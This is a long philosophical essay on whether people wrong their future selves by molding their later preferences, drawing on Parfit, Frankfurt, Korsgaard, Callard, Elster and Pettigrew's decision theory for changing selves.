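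The day self and the night self also take turns. Each will be in charge again within hours, so each can retaliate and has reason to keep a bargain. Fogel and the businessman do not alternate. The radical can do a great deal to the businessman, who can do nothing in return except disappoint him. They do not have roughly equal powers and can't attack each other, so two of Rawls's conditions fail. Sebo claims only that being in the circumstances of justice is enough for having duties, so his argument does not show that Fogel owes his older self nothing. But it does not cover one-way changes like Fogel's and the heir's, in which people most often want to control what they will later believe.

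Sebo says little about molding itself. He notes that you and Doug could end your conflict for good by conditioning yourselves always to want the same things, but he thinks this is not the best response, partly because you might have good reason to stay divided to some extent. Two people who freely agreed to it would presumably wrong nobody. But a poet who used her shift to condition the punk out of existence would be doing exactly what the fair rules are meant to prevent.

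### Taking sides

Toby Ord's pledge is a good test of Sebo's standard. In a comment on Hanson's post *Future Self Paternalism*, Ord wrote that he would be happy to coerce a future self whose preferences had become less moral. Most people would not say that about a friend. But Ord had mild terms in mind. He would break the pledge if, say, he needed a year's salary to save his life, and he only wanted to ensure that his later self had very good reasons for breaking it. A later Ord could probably accept that as fair. Whether it is fair to hold him to it depends, as with the Russian, on what he owes to others. If people with decent incomes have a duty to give a tenth of them to the poor, Ord is like someone who makes a friend pay a debt. If giving is generous but optional, he is forcing another person to be generous, which looks wrong if a future self has the same claims as a friend.

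*More On Future Self Paternalism* defends such constraints on the grounds that the present self comes first and that it need only outdo the later self at its weakest moment. Both defenses seem weaker if the later self is treated as another person. Parents also come first and inevitably shape their children's circumstances, but nobody infers that they may settle what their children will believe at forty. The post itself concludes that the present self has to consider what is good for the later one, which sounds more like a duty of care than a license. As for the second defense, nearly everyone is wiser than a drunk friend, which is a reason to take the friend's car keys for the evening but doesn't justify restrictions that apply when the friend is sober. Fogel was guarding against a later self who would be a conservative businessman even when thinking clearly.

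Even in a moment of weakness, it isn't obvious when a person's wishes should be overridden. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) recalled a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick* in which Ahab has just lost his leg. Three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands that he may die without it, but he begs them not to do it. Afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling, an economist, first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors. He then wondered what his thanks would prove, since if you hurt someone else to save my life, my gratitude doesn't show that you did right.

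Schelling concluded that he could not weigh Ahab's hour of agony against Ahab's later life, just as he could not weigh one man's pain against another man's survival. He still sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but without having weighed the two, and he was not facing the hot iron himself. He similarly remarked that he wrote about people who won't get out of bed only when he was awake, so no one spoke for the person who wanted to stay in bed.

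Schelling thought that a change of mood sets two selves against each other only when a person wants now to defeat what he will want later. Someone who expects to want a film tonight usually books a hotel room with a television, but someone who wants to stop himself from watching asks for a room without one. The first person plans for his changing wants like a fair-minded manager. Schelling could find no such manager in the second case, only selves that take turns being in charge and are never present together to negotiate. He claimed only that people act *as if* this were so, though the longer he thought about it, the less sure he was that it wasn't literally true.

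According to Schelling, American law does not choose between such selves. A man can't check into a weight-loss clinic and authorize it to hold him when he asks to leave, because one may not make a contract with oneself. Schelling saw this as a gap and imagined ways for the state to enforce private vows, from a standing search warrant for cigarettes to a register of people whom no bar may serve. He also saw that such enforcement could go wrong. A smoker who has promised to forfeit money if he smokes may learn that he is dying and no longer has a reason to quit. The worse self may also act first and use the law to guarantee its supply of liquor, which is a problem for any view that lets present selves bind later ones.

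If a later self is like another person, outsiders may also have reason to step in on its behalf, which defenders of the view might not welcome. Parfit accepted this consequence. He thought we ought to stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, though he admitted that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders often can't tell what is a mistake. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, a paper written for *Inquiry*, applies the idea to a recovered alcoholic who could keep her grown child from ever coming to see drink as worth choosing. This would normally be a serious intrusion, but the person the drinking would ruin lives fifty years later and may have little in common with the one who enjoys it, so the mother's interference begins to resemble protecting one person from another.

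The paper rejects the reply that the child owns all of his successive selves and may do what he likes with them. It argues that only a self at some particular time ever decides anything, and that it is hard to see why the self deciding now should own the rest. It concludes that a threat to the future self weakens the case against interfering but does not always defeat it. Still, Fogel's father could have used this argument to claim that he was looking after the older Fogel, who would want a house and a salary and whom the young man was about to impoverish. That may seem a weak excuse for indoctrinating one's son, perhaps because most of us think the young man had some authority over his own later life that no friend of the older man could have had.

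### What people do to their future selves

Psychologists have tested whether people treat their future selves as they treat other people. The magazine Nautilus describes an experiment that Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy published in 2008. They told college students that a study of disgust needed people to drink a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce, and that the more they drank, the more science would gain. Students deciding how much to drink that day agreed to two tablespoons. Those deciding how much they would drink the next semester, or how much other students would drink, chose an average of half a cup, four times as much.

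Pronin took this to show that we think of our future selves in the third person. The figures fit that reading, but they could also arise because the taste of ketchup and soy sauce is vivid to someone about to drink it and faint to someone deciding for another student or for themselves next term. Students may also have hoped to get out of a commitment that was months away.

There seems to be no published replication of the drink experiment, and related findings have a mixed record. FORRT's *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one replication, from 2021, of an earlier study by Pronin and Ross on how people describe themselves at other times. Its results were mixed. FORRT's *To Know and to Care* lists a failed replication, from 2026, of a study that had linked people's spending to how connected they felt to their future selves.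 In the new data, people still bought less when they had other uses for the money in mind, but how connected they felt did not change this effect. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two large replications that cast doubt on whether writing to one's future self makes people less inclined to delinquency or risky investments.

Other studies suggest that the comparison with strangers is too simple. According to the John Templeton Foundation, the psychologists Burum and Gilbert suspected that people would leave more unpleasant work to a future self who was going to suffer, since people tend to be kinder to those who are thriving. They led some participants to expect a drink that tasted of squid and cheese and others to expect a delicious one. Both groups left the same amount of work for later. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) found in four studies that people who expected to change more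 over time gave more to others. Three of the studies used real donations to charity, and one used imagined choices about sharing with loved ones. These results roughly fit Parfit's view that the line between oneself and others matters less to people who see their present and future selves as only loosely connected.

Better data would not show what anyone owes a future self. Suppose every student did see the self who would drink next semester as a stranger. A careless student could use this to justify giving that self half a cup, while Parfit could use it to argue against doing so. Both would be relying on a view about how to treat strangers, which the experiment didn't test. The students were willing to assign other people four times as much of the drink as they would take themselves, but that doesn't show what other people are due.

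### Whether a future self can release anyone

Silver's suggestion that Sarah Connor might owe it to herself to stay as she is faces the objection that she could release herself from the duty. The philosopher Marcus Singer raised this objection against all duties to oneself in 1959, and concluded that a duty so easily waived is not a duty. Viganò answers with Paul Schofield's argument that if I owe something to my later self, only that later self can release me, and she isn't there yet when I have to do my duty. For example, a boy who wants to smoke cannot get permission from the man he will become, who will have the cancer.

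This is neat, but a future self who is not yet there to waive a duty can't consent to anything in advance either. Someone who books a dentist appointment for Thursday commits her Thursday self to an hour in the chair. If that self were a friend, she would have to ask the friend first, but she can't ask her future self. The sensible reply is that we may presume the later self's consent, as surgeons do with unconscious patients. But presumed consent can also lift duties, so some of the duties that Schofield thought nobody could waive will lapse whenever the later self would have agreed.

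People also give up their later selves' claims all the time. A man who forgives a loan due next year waives his later self's claim to the money, and if he asks for it next year, the borrower can rightly refuse. Otherwise almost no contract or gift would be secure. There are limits, most famously Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery. Within those limits, a person today appears to have the authority to speak for his self of next year, which no friend can do for another without permission. Singer's objection therefore still has force wherever today's person has that authority. Schofield's answer needs some account of where that authority ends, and Viganò's list of things that every later self needs is one candidate.

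Past selves raise the same problem. If a duty to a future self binds me because that self isn't there to release me, then promises I made to myself at ten should bind me for good, since the child can't release me either. The Russian's wife reasoned this way about her husband. Viganò avoids this conclusion by letting each later self veto its predecessors' plans, on the ground that an agent who carries out someone else's principles is not living by her own. That is plausible for plans, but it means that earlier selves lose their claims as time passes while later selves do not, so the friend analogy holds in only one direction.

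Schofield's answer faces its worst difficulty when the present self can shape the preferences of the later self who will judge it. If what I may do to my later self depends on what she would agree to, the easiest way to stay within my rights is to shape her so that she agrees. A parent could do the same to a child, or a cult to a recruit, and we don't think the resulting agreement would justify how they were treated. A debtor who hypnotizes his creditor into forgiving a loan still owes the money. By the same reasoning, if Fogel had molded himself into an old radical who was grateful for having stayed poor, his gratitude wouldn't show that he had wronged nobody. But we can't dismiss every approval that an earlier self helped to produce. Every adult's preferences come partly from her own earlier choices, so no later self could then release anyone from an obligation. There must be a difference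 between molding that invalidates a person's consent and influence that leaves it valid. Comparing the future self to a friend doesn't explain that difference, since friends change one another's tastes for years without hypnosis and nobody thinks this is wrong.

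## The view that shaping one's own preferences is ordinary agency

The third position holds that people change what they want as part of running their lives, much as they change where they live. Whoever makes the change also lives with it, so there is no second person to wrong. A woman who takes up the piano, for example, expects that in a few years she will want to practice. She would be puzzled if someone asked whether her later self had agreed to this, and on this view she would be right to be. The position fits the way most people talk about giving up drink or learning to like vegetables. But preferences also change when other people hypnotize us or when hardship wears us down, so the position needs to explain what makes a change someone's own doing.

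### Desires about desires

The best-known account, which Harry Frankfurt gave in 1971, starts from second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) described how someone can be absorbed in whatever is going on in her mind and also stand back from it, approving of some of her feelings and disapproving of others. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may wish that she didn't. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. This is more than wanting to have the desire, since a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin, to understand his patients, without wanting it to make him take the drug.

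Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he sides with the second desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, the wanton can also have conflicting desires, but has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving. Scanlon explains that this addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

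A smoker who sets out to stop wanting cigarettes starts as an unwilling addict. Suppose she buys nicotine patches, tells her friends, and goes for a walk after dinner, when she used to smoke. After a year the craving has gone. Frankfurt wrote that a person exercises freedom of the will "in securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions", which describes her year fairly well. By changing what she wants, she has become freer. If the craving had vanished overnight after a bout of flu, she would have the will she wanted only by luck.

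No one in this story seems to have a complaint. The woman wanted to stop smoking, and now that she has, she is glad. The only other person who might object is the smoker she would have become if she hadn't tried, and that smoker would probably still wish she could quit. The case is easy because all three have the same second-order preference.

Fogel's case is harder because, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. The young radical wanted to keep caring about the movement, whereas the businessman would probably have been relieved that he no longer did. Each would have approved of the desires he acted on, so Frankfurt's account gives no reason to favour one over the other.

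Pettigrew also raises an older doubt about why second-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with first-order ones. *It's Easy Being Free* describes a woman with this conflict who could, with enough therapy, bring the desires she acts on into line with her second-order ones. A different therapist might help a smoker to stop minding that she smokes. Her desires would then match just as well, but smoking would still harm her health. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles focus on which higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. That may help with the smoker, if she has no doubt that she wants to be healthy, but Fogel could have been wholehearted about one thing in 1948 and another in 1970.

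### One life to lead

Frankfurt's account gives no reason to treat the radical and the businessman as the same agent. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, offers one in reply to Parfit, who thought that the connections within a life weaken over the decades. She grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her identical to whoever will occupy her body in the future, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent.

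She begins with a single moment, because even then a person has many conflicting desires and it isn't obvious what makes them one person. One patient, whose surgeons had cut the nerves joining the two halves of his brain, tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. If the two halves of a brain never coordinated, neither could get anything done. A person has only one body to act with, so they have to settle their conflicts. When they deliberate, they also think of themselves as something over and above their desires, which chooses among them for reasons rather than waiting to see which is strongest.

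Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. Most of what people care about, such as careers, friendships and families, takes years, and nobody can pursue these things without treating the person who will carry them on as herself. Korsgaard reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She also denies that a present self could first work out what it wants and then ask whether to cooperate with later selves. Even a trivial action takes time, and a woman who sees herself as training to be a doctor already identifies with her future self.

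She compares a person to a state. Parfit had compared a person to a nation, which consists of people living together in certain ways on a territory. A state exists only where those people have adopted a procedure for making decisions, so that some of their choices count as the choices of all, but it requires no further entity beyond them. If the comparison is right, a person who revises her own values resembles a state that amends its constitution by the procedure laid down in it, and a person whose values someone else rewrites is more like a conquered country.

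Korsgaard makes a similar point about personal change. Philosophers who write about personal identity often use stories in which a mad surgeon alters someone's character, and she suspects that the victims seem to become different people largely because the surgeon chose the change and they did not. In her view, someone can change greatly and remain the same person if the changes come from their own actions, or from reactions for which they are responsible. The method matters much less. A coward who sincerely wants to be brave may take a pill, if one exists, instead of practicing for years, and by this standard the smoker could have used hypnosis.

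This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a great change must replace one person with another, but it doesn't show that a person can't wrong her later self. States often wrong their own citizens, and a government that runs up debts may wrong citizens who haven't been born. Korsgaard could answer that a citizen can act apart from the state, whereas a self cut off from its past and future can't really act at all. That seems right about a self that lasts for an afternoon, but it is less clear about Fogel the businessman, who could have run a company for thirty years without consulting anything he believed as a young radical.

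### When the projects lose their point

Anomaly (2008) objects in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Korsgaard's argument doesn't establish that anyone is a single agent from youth to old age. The argument shows that people with projects must think of themselves as lasting for as long as those projects take. But a rewarding project can take a few weeks, a friendship can last a few years, and people often change their plans.

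Anomaly also doubts that practical reasoning can be kept separate from facts about persons. Someone deciding which subway train to take to Brooklyn has to rely on facts about where the trains go, and facts about how much of oneself will survive may be just as relevant to a decision. A man who learns that he has Alzheimer's disease may come to believe that the patient in ten years will be himself only to some degree, and he can believe this while making plans.

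Fogel is a good test because he foresaw the change, and it threatened the project that was supposed to unify him. In 1948 his life was organized around the movement. To carry out that project, he had to think of himself as the man who would still be working for it in 1955. He didn't have to identify with a man who would have given it up. If anything, he had to treat that man as an obstacle, which he did. So a shared purpose unifies a person only as long as the purpose lasts.

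The businessman would still have been tied to the radical in more basic ways, though. He would have had the same body, the same debts and probably the same friends, and would have had to keep the radical's promises. Fogel could not have signed a lease or married without treating the later man as himself, whatever that man would think about labor unions. Korsgaard's point about having only one body to act with applies to both of them. This seems enough to explain why Fogel may make decisions that bind the businessman without asking him, but it doesn't show that he may make any decision he likes.

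There may be no general answer to how much a person's values must stay the same. In 2009 someone asked the website AskPhilosophers what to do if an angel revealed that at sixty he would love the music of Kenny G, which he now hated, and that the records would by then be scarce. The philosopher Church (2009) replied that it depended on how much he cared about his future self and how much he wanted that self to resemble him. People need some stability to make plans and promises, and so to have a self at all, but she thought rationality couldn't determine how much was desirable. She also said that caring nothing for a future self would be immoral, partly because we have special obligations to those we have helped to create. A strict defender of the third position would not make this concession to the friend analogy.

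### Working toward a value one can't yet see

The smoker knows exactly what she will gain by changing, since she already values her health. Callard calls this kind of change self-cultivation. Her example in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) comes from her own life. She was a vegetarian, and while visiting relatives in Hungary she decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest. Because she already valued hospitality, she set out to eat meat and even to enjoy it, which meant changing her tastes but nothing deeper about herself.

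Callard contrasts this with aspiration, in which a person works to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. Bill, for example, has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. None of this helps with his other pursuits, and it takes time and money he could have spent on them. He isn't trying to relax or to seem sophisticated. If asked why he does it, he can say that music is valuable in itself, but the words will sound hollow because he doesn't appreciate that value yet and has only an inkling that he is missing something.

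Callard thinks Bill is neither acting on a value he already has nor undergoing a change that isn't his own work. In her book *Aspiration*, which Katsafanas (2019) discusses in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, she compares two students in a music class who both want a good grade. One would be happy with any method of getting it. The other may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would reject a shortcut that left her unable to appreciate the music. Callard says that this second student acts on a single "proleptic" reason with two faces, the grade that appeals to the person she is now and the love of music that belongs to the person she is trying to become.

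Katsafanas doubts that explaining this requires a new kind of reason. He used to detest running but kept at it because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. Running became easier, he noticed new pleasures in it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to continue at each stage, though those reasons changed along the way. He also points out that people understand few of their goals completely, so the student's vagueness about music isn't unusual. She can say that people she respects love it and that she wants to find out why. On either view, people can themselves bring about changes that their earlier values didn't call for, though Katsafanas considers such changes more ordinary than Callard does.

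Bill's case also weakens the comparison between shaping oneself and owning a slave. The owner in the 2009 argument would mold the slave to share the owner's preferences. Bill does almost the reverse, since he treats a later self's taste as better than his own and tries to acquire it. His relation to that later self is more like a pupil's to a teacher than a master's to a slave. Not all self-shaping is like this, and Fogel's was not, but Bill's case shows that a person can try to change her later preferences without imposing her present ones.

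### Choosing and drifting

Others have argued that reasons can't settle the largest decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A shopper facing a row of identical boxes of corn flakes has no reason to deliberate, so she just picks one (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). Decisions to have a child or leave one's country are at the other extreme, because they change what a person cares about most. Ullmann-Margalit called a choice of this kind opting when the person makes it knowingly, can't reverse it and remains aware of the life she didn't choose.

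In an earlier essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with two other ways of being transformed. A convert feels that there is only one way to go. A person who drifts takes one small step after another and sees only later that they added up to a large change. For example, someone might take a summer job at a bank, accept a promotion, buy an apartment near the office and notice at forty that she no longer wants to be a painter.

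She thought that opting was neither rational nor irrational, because it "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". Choosing by the values of either personality would arbitrarily favor that one. Callard replies that this leaves out the process of getting from one to the other. A prospective mother who spends time with other people's children and slowly works out what she might love about having her own is not leaping from one set of reasons to another. This reply is plausible for changes that people can approach gradually, but it helps less with someone who finds herself pregnant and has a few weeks to decide.

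If authorship is what matters, deliberately molding one's future preferences has a better claim to respect than drifting, even though the molding looked so much like slave-owning. The painter drifted, so her later preferences are less her own than those of someone who decided at twenty-five that she would rather be a banker. Drifting may seem more modest because a person who drifts never tries to dictate what she will want later, but her employer may end up shaping those preferences instead.

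A person can also foresee a change in her preferences without aiming at it, as Fogel would have if he had taken the meat-packing job for the cause's sake, knowing that his convictions would fade. The change wouldn't simply have happened to him. In a footnote, Callard describes a similar case, a job that she can see would make her jaded and cynical. She would accept it only if she thought the good she could do there outweighed this harm to her, so the change would still be a response to her reasons. Someone who foresees the drift and goes ahead has therefore made a choice, even if she would rather not call it one.

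### Autonomy at what time, and whose

Defenders of the third position usually appeal to autonomy, which Pettigrew describes as self-authorship. On many accounts, a person's preferences can come from her family or her genes and still be autonomous if she would endorse them on reflection. Pettigrew asks when she must endorse them. Suppose a man who values independence joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always become more conformist. If he only has to endorse his preferences while he has them, then he is autonomous as a conformist officer, but so is an addict who approves of his addiction. If he must also have endorsed them beforehand, then he isn't autonomous, and neither is a happy adoptive parent who once preferred a life of friends and volunteer work, even though she chose to adopt.

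It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of the selves that make up that person. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a man deciding whether to look at social media. His preferences will change if he logs on and change back when he logs off.

| Time | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | Five minutes online | None | Thirty minutes |
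| 1:05, if he has logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1:31, after logging off | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If he logs on meaning to stay for five minutes, he will stay for thirty, which he thinks worst both before and after. If he foresees this, he will stay off and get his second choice. He can do better by installing an app at 12:59 that logs him off after five minutes, as long as the app isn't too much trouble. But the app removes the option of staying on, which he will want most at 1:05. Many theorists hold that removing options, especially ones a person would have taken, reduces his autonomy. If autonomy belongs to the self at each moment, he has reduced the autonomy of his 1:05 self, but if it belongs to the whole person, he has directed his own conduct in a way he will largely approve of.

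Suppose he instead trains himself to find social media dull. This would remove no options, so by that measure it would be gentler than the app. Yet it interferes more with his mind, and we would probably think doing it to someone else was worse than hiding their phone. Counting options therefore leaves out much of what worries people about molding.

Pettigrew says he has no solutions. The third position needs autonomy to belong mainly to the whole person, since otherwise the self at 1:05 is a second party. Korsgaard's argument supports this claim over a single afternoon, because the man at 1:00 and the man at 1:05 are doing the same day's work. It supports the claim less well for the police recruit, whose independence and later conformity don't serve a common plan.

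### Learning to want less

Callard says she assumes the changes she discusses are for the better. According to the magazine The Point, the philosopher Kate Manne objected that Callard had championed aspiration without accounting for the harmful things that are also called aspiration. Everyone who defends self-shaping as ordinary agency faces a related problem. People train themselves out of wanting things because poverty, the law or their families stand in the way, and they can do so as deliberately as the smoker does.

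Imagine a woman who wants to be a doctor in a country where no medical school admits women. After some unhappy years she decides that the wish is ruining her life, and she works at getting rid of it. She stops reading about medicine, avoids a cousin who is a student and takes up gardening. By forty she runs a household and wants nothing else. Something has gone badly wrong here, even though she passes every test so far. She wanted to lose her ambition and did so by her own efforts, which is what Frankfurt asked for. In Korsgaard's terms, she is the author of the change. She also approved of it before and after, so Pettigrew's question about timing raises no difficulty.

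Korsgaard quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that people come to have no inclinations except customary ones, until "the mind itself is bowed to the yoke." But Mill was describing people to whom it never occurs to want anything else, whereas this woman had another desire and decided to stop wanting it.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the standard account of such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the fox's new preference adaptive. It forms without the fox's awareness, because wanting what one can't have is uncomfortable. Elster distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately fit their wants to their circumstances, as Stoics and Buddhists have advised. He thought that only adaptive preferences were at odds with autonomy. He also noticed that people with adaptive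 preferences tend to belittle what they can't get, whereas those who plan their character are more likely to find new merits in what they can get.

Elster also proposed a formal condition. A person's preferences are not autonomous if, for any two options x and y, she prefers x to y with one set of opportunities and y to x with another. A strong preference may still fade into indifference when her opportunities change. In the example, x is keeping house and y is studying medicine. If the medical schools open to women and she finds that she would now rather study, her contentment was adaptive. If she still prefers keeping house, she satisfies the condition.

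Oddly, this means that the more thoroughly she has extinguished her ambition, the more autonomous she seems. The condition also doesn't depend on where the obstacle comes from. A man who is too short for professional basketball may come to prefer accountancy, and might prefer basketball again if he grew a foot. His preference fails the test, just as hers would if the schools opened and she changed her mind, but few people would find his disturbing. Her case disturbs us mostly because other people closed the schools to her and had no right to.

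That is a criticism of those people, and it doesn't depend on how she adapted. They wronged her while she still wanted to study, and her contentment now doesn't excuse them. Nor can they justify keeping the schools closed because she has stopped asking. The distinction between deliberate and unconscious adaptation matters less here than Elster's account suggests, because a woman who carefully planned her resignation has as strong a case against the schools as one who resigned herself without noticing.

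We can also criticize how she shaped her preferences without supposing that she wronged anyone. She may have given up more than she needed to. She could have stopped longing for a medical career while still believing it was a good one, just as the fox could have admitted that the grapes were sweet and gone home. Then, if the schools had opened when she was thirty-five, she might have noticed and applied. If she persuaded herself that medicine was dull or unsuitable for women, she also came to believe something false. These are failings of prudence and honesty, but it may be too harsh to hold them against her, because keeping an ambition half alive for twenty years is painful and she couldn't have known whether the schools would ever open.

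Saying that she wronged her future self would add little to these criticisms and would mainly blame the wrong person. It would also be hard to say which self she wronged, since the woman of forty is content and the doctor who might have complained never existed. She still exercised her own agency, much as a person does when handing a wallet to a robber. She did what made sense with the options she had, and other people were at fault for leaving her no better ones.

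## The view that present and future selves should share the decision

The smoker who quit and the woman who gave up on medicine each decided alone what their later selves would want. The fourth position holds that they should have decided partly on those selves' behalf. This idea came up briefly in the 2009 exchange. The comparison with slavery had suggested that people who care about their future selves will leave those selves' preferences alone. After further thought, one participant concluded that caring about future selves couldn't justify leaving their preferences alone. The participant argued that there should be some set of compromise preferences that would leave the present self and the future selves all better off if a person bound herself to it from now on.

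### A bargain across one life

Fogel's choice is a good test of this view, though the figures here are invented. Suppose his adult life has two equal periods, and the young radical controls the first and the businessman the second. If each self does as he pleases, he gets 10 from his own period and 0 from the other's. As a compromise, Fogel could work in meat-packing throughout and give a large share of his pay to the movement, which is close to what his father proposed. If both selves value each period of that life at 7, each gets 14 in total instead of 10.

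The two selves gain from a mixed life only if each values it at more than half the life he wanted, as the figure of 7 assumes. At exactly half, each would get 5 from each period and 10 in all, and they would have nothing to gain. Fogel's father could promise more than half, because a well-paid man can hire several activists. A believer and an atheist who had to share a life would probably do worse, since going to church on alternate Sundays would satisfy neither.

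The bargain also has to hold up even if one self cheats. The table shows what happens if one self keeps to the compromise in his own period and the other does as he pleases.

| Who keeps to the compromise | Radical's total | Businessman's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 14 | 14 |
| Only the businessman | 17 | 7 |
| Only the radical | 7 | 17 |

Fogel feared the last row, in which his gifts to the movement would stop. Being able to bind the businessman to go on paying would have given him a reason to accept. But with that power he could have done even better by spending his own years as an activist and binding only the businessman, which gives him 17. The businessman can't retaliate against his earlier self, so the earlier self has to keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

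The radical also has to set the terms of the compromise. One worth 8 per period to him and 6 to the businessman would give them 16 and 12 over two periods, so both would still do better than 10. Two friends could argue about which version was fair, but here the radical has to represent both sides and would very likely favor his own.

The figures also depend on the businessman caring how the radical spent the first period. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, gives a reason to doubt that he does. Someone who loves grapes now but expects to dislike them in old age may still rate grapes in old age highly. She probably means only that she would enjoy them if she had them now, and she is content for her older self to eat something else. Moreno calls such an attitude counterfactual and distinguishes it from a real wish about what happens in the other period. If the businessman merely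 thinks that he would hate to be an activist, without minding that he used to be one, he gains nothing from a compromise in the first period and ends up with 7 when he could have had 10. To come out ahead, he must value the change in the first period at more than 3, looking back. Moreno notes that people do regret hard times in their past, but seldom as strongly as they disliked them at the time.

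The philosopher Krister Bykvist measures how well off a person is in a period only by her attitude to that period at the time. By this measure, each self scores 10 if they act alone and 7 if they compromise. Moreno objects that if the young self minds what the old one will do, it is arbitrary to ignore that just because the action comes later. Her objection fits the radical, who cared what became of the movement after his own time in it. It fits the businessman less well, and the bargain has to benefit both.

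A deeper objection is that the 2009 proposal called for compromise *preferences*, which both selves would hold. This prevents cheating, because each self would already want the compromise. But the 14 credited to the later self is the value that a man with a businessman's preferences would put on a life of compromise, and if Fogel molds his later self to want the compromise, that man never exists. The man who lives in his place may value the same life at 20 or any other figure, depending on how Fogel molded him. He will be pleased with his life, but a man molded into a lifelong radical would have been pleased too, so his satisfaction doesn't show that the compromise is better for the later self than lifelong radicalism, as the argument was supposed to show.

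The radical still gains, because he exists before the change. As Macintosh argued, things can turn out as a person wanted even after he has stopped wanting them to. So the plan is good by the radical's present preferences, and Omohundro's book-lover would have accepted something similar when it agreed to divide its efforts between books and newspapers. Neither needs altruism to accept such a plan. A pledge like Ord's avoids the problem, because the later self keeps his own preferences and is there to receive the 14. But then somebody must make him keep the pledge, which compromise preferences were meant to make unnecessary.

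### Averaging the selves

A more developed theory combines the selves' views when a decision has to be made, without requiring them to agree. Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves*, published as a book in 2019, with his own long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He preferred his current life, with time for friends, but had seen others become parents and come to value time with their children more. He didn't know whether to decide by the values he had or by those he might acquire.

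Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves, with the present self making decisions for the group. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), he compares this self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among its members. The head may favor her own projects a little, but she must also give weight to her colleagues' projects.

In orthodox decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Pettigrew keeps this procedure but takes an outcome's value to be a weighted average of the values that the selves who exist in that outcome put on it. The probabilities are still those of the present self. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that sensible present beliefs will already have taken other selves' beliefs into account.

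Suppose that staying childless is worth 10 to every self, while parenthood is worth 4 to the present self and 12 to the parent he would become. If the present self has weight *w*, the parent has the remaining 1 − *w*, and the value of parenthood is

4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*.

This is more than 10 only if *w* is below one quarter. With equal weights parenthood comes to 8, and he should stay childless.

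Pettigrew defends averaging with a principle of minimal mutilation, on which a joint view should depart from the members' own views no more than it must. If two selves value parenthood at 4 and 12, a joint value of 15 is further from both numbers than 12 is. Any joint value above 12 or below 4 is likewise further from both than it needs to be.

The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that nobody can supply the 12 in advance, because people can learn what parenthood is like for them only by becoming parents. Pettigrew responds by treating uncertainty about one's later values like any other uncertainty and giving each possibility a probability. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that he will come to value parenthood at 12 and a 20 percent chance that he will still value it at 4. Its expected value is then 0.8(12 − 8*w*) + 0.2 × 4, or 10.4 − 6.4*w*, so parenthood is the better choice only if the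 present self's weight is below one sixteenth. If the chance of a change is 75 percent or lower, no weight is small enough. Paul also worries about authenticity, since a person who relies on statistics about how others changed may not be choosing for reasons of her own.

Pettigrew also considers ways of deciding that need no averaging. In one example, a pension company offers Erik a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety, if he pays £50 now. He would love the trip today but would probably hate it at ninety. One could say that Erik will always value enjoyment and that only the things he enjoys will change, so he should keep his £50. That seems right about Erik, but a new parent comes to care about somebody new, which is more than a change in what he enjoys. Another approach would rely on second-order preferences. Giang thinks that joking is a waste of time, yet he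 would like to value frivolity slightly more, and spending time with a friend could teach him to. Strohmaier (2021), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a review of the book, suggests that such preferences deserve more than the three pages the book gives them, especially as they reappear in a later chapter.

The rule that only selves who exist in an outcome may judge it matters in Cheragh's case. She has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had. Suppose her present self values writing it at 10 and not writing it at 6, and the author with higher standards would value having written it at 5. If her present self has weight *w*, writing is worth 10*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 5*w*, against 6 for not writing, so she should write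 the book if *w* is more than a fifth. If she never writes it, her later self will think the novel would have been worth 10, but that judgment doesn't count because that self doesn't exist in the outcome where she writes it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, similarly holds that whether someone should choose a life doesn't depend on how she would have felt about it had she never led it.

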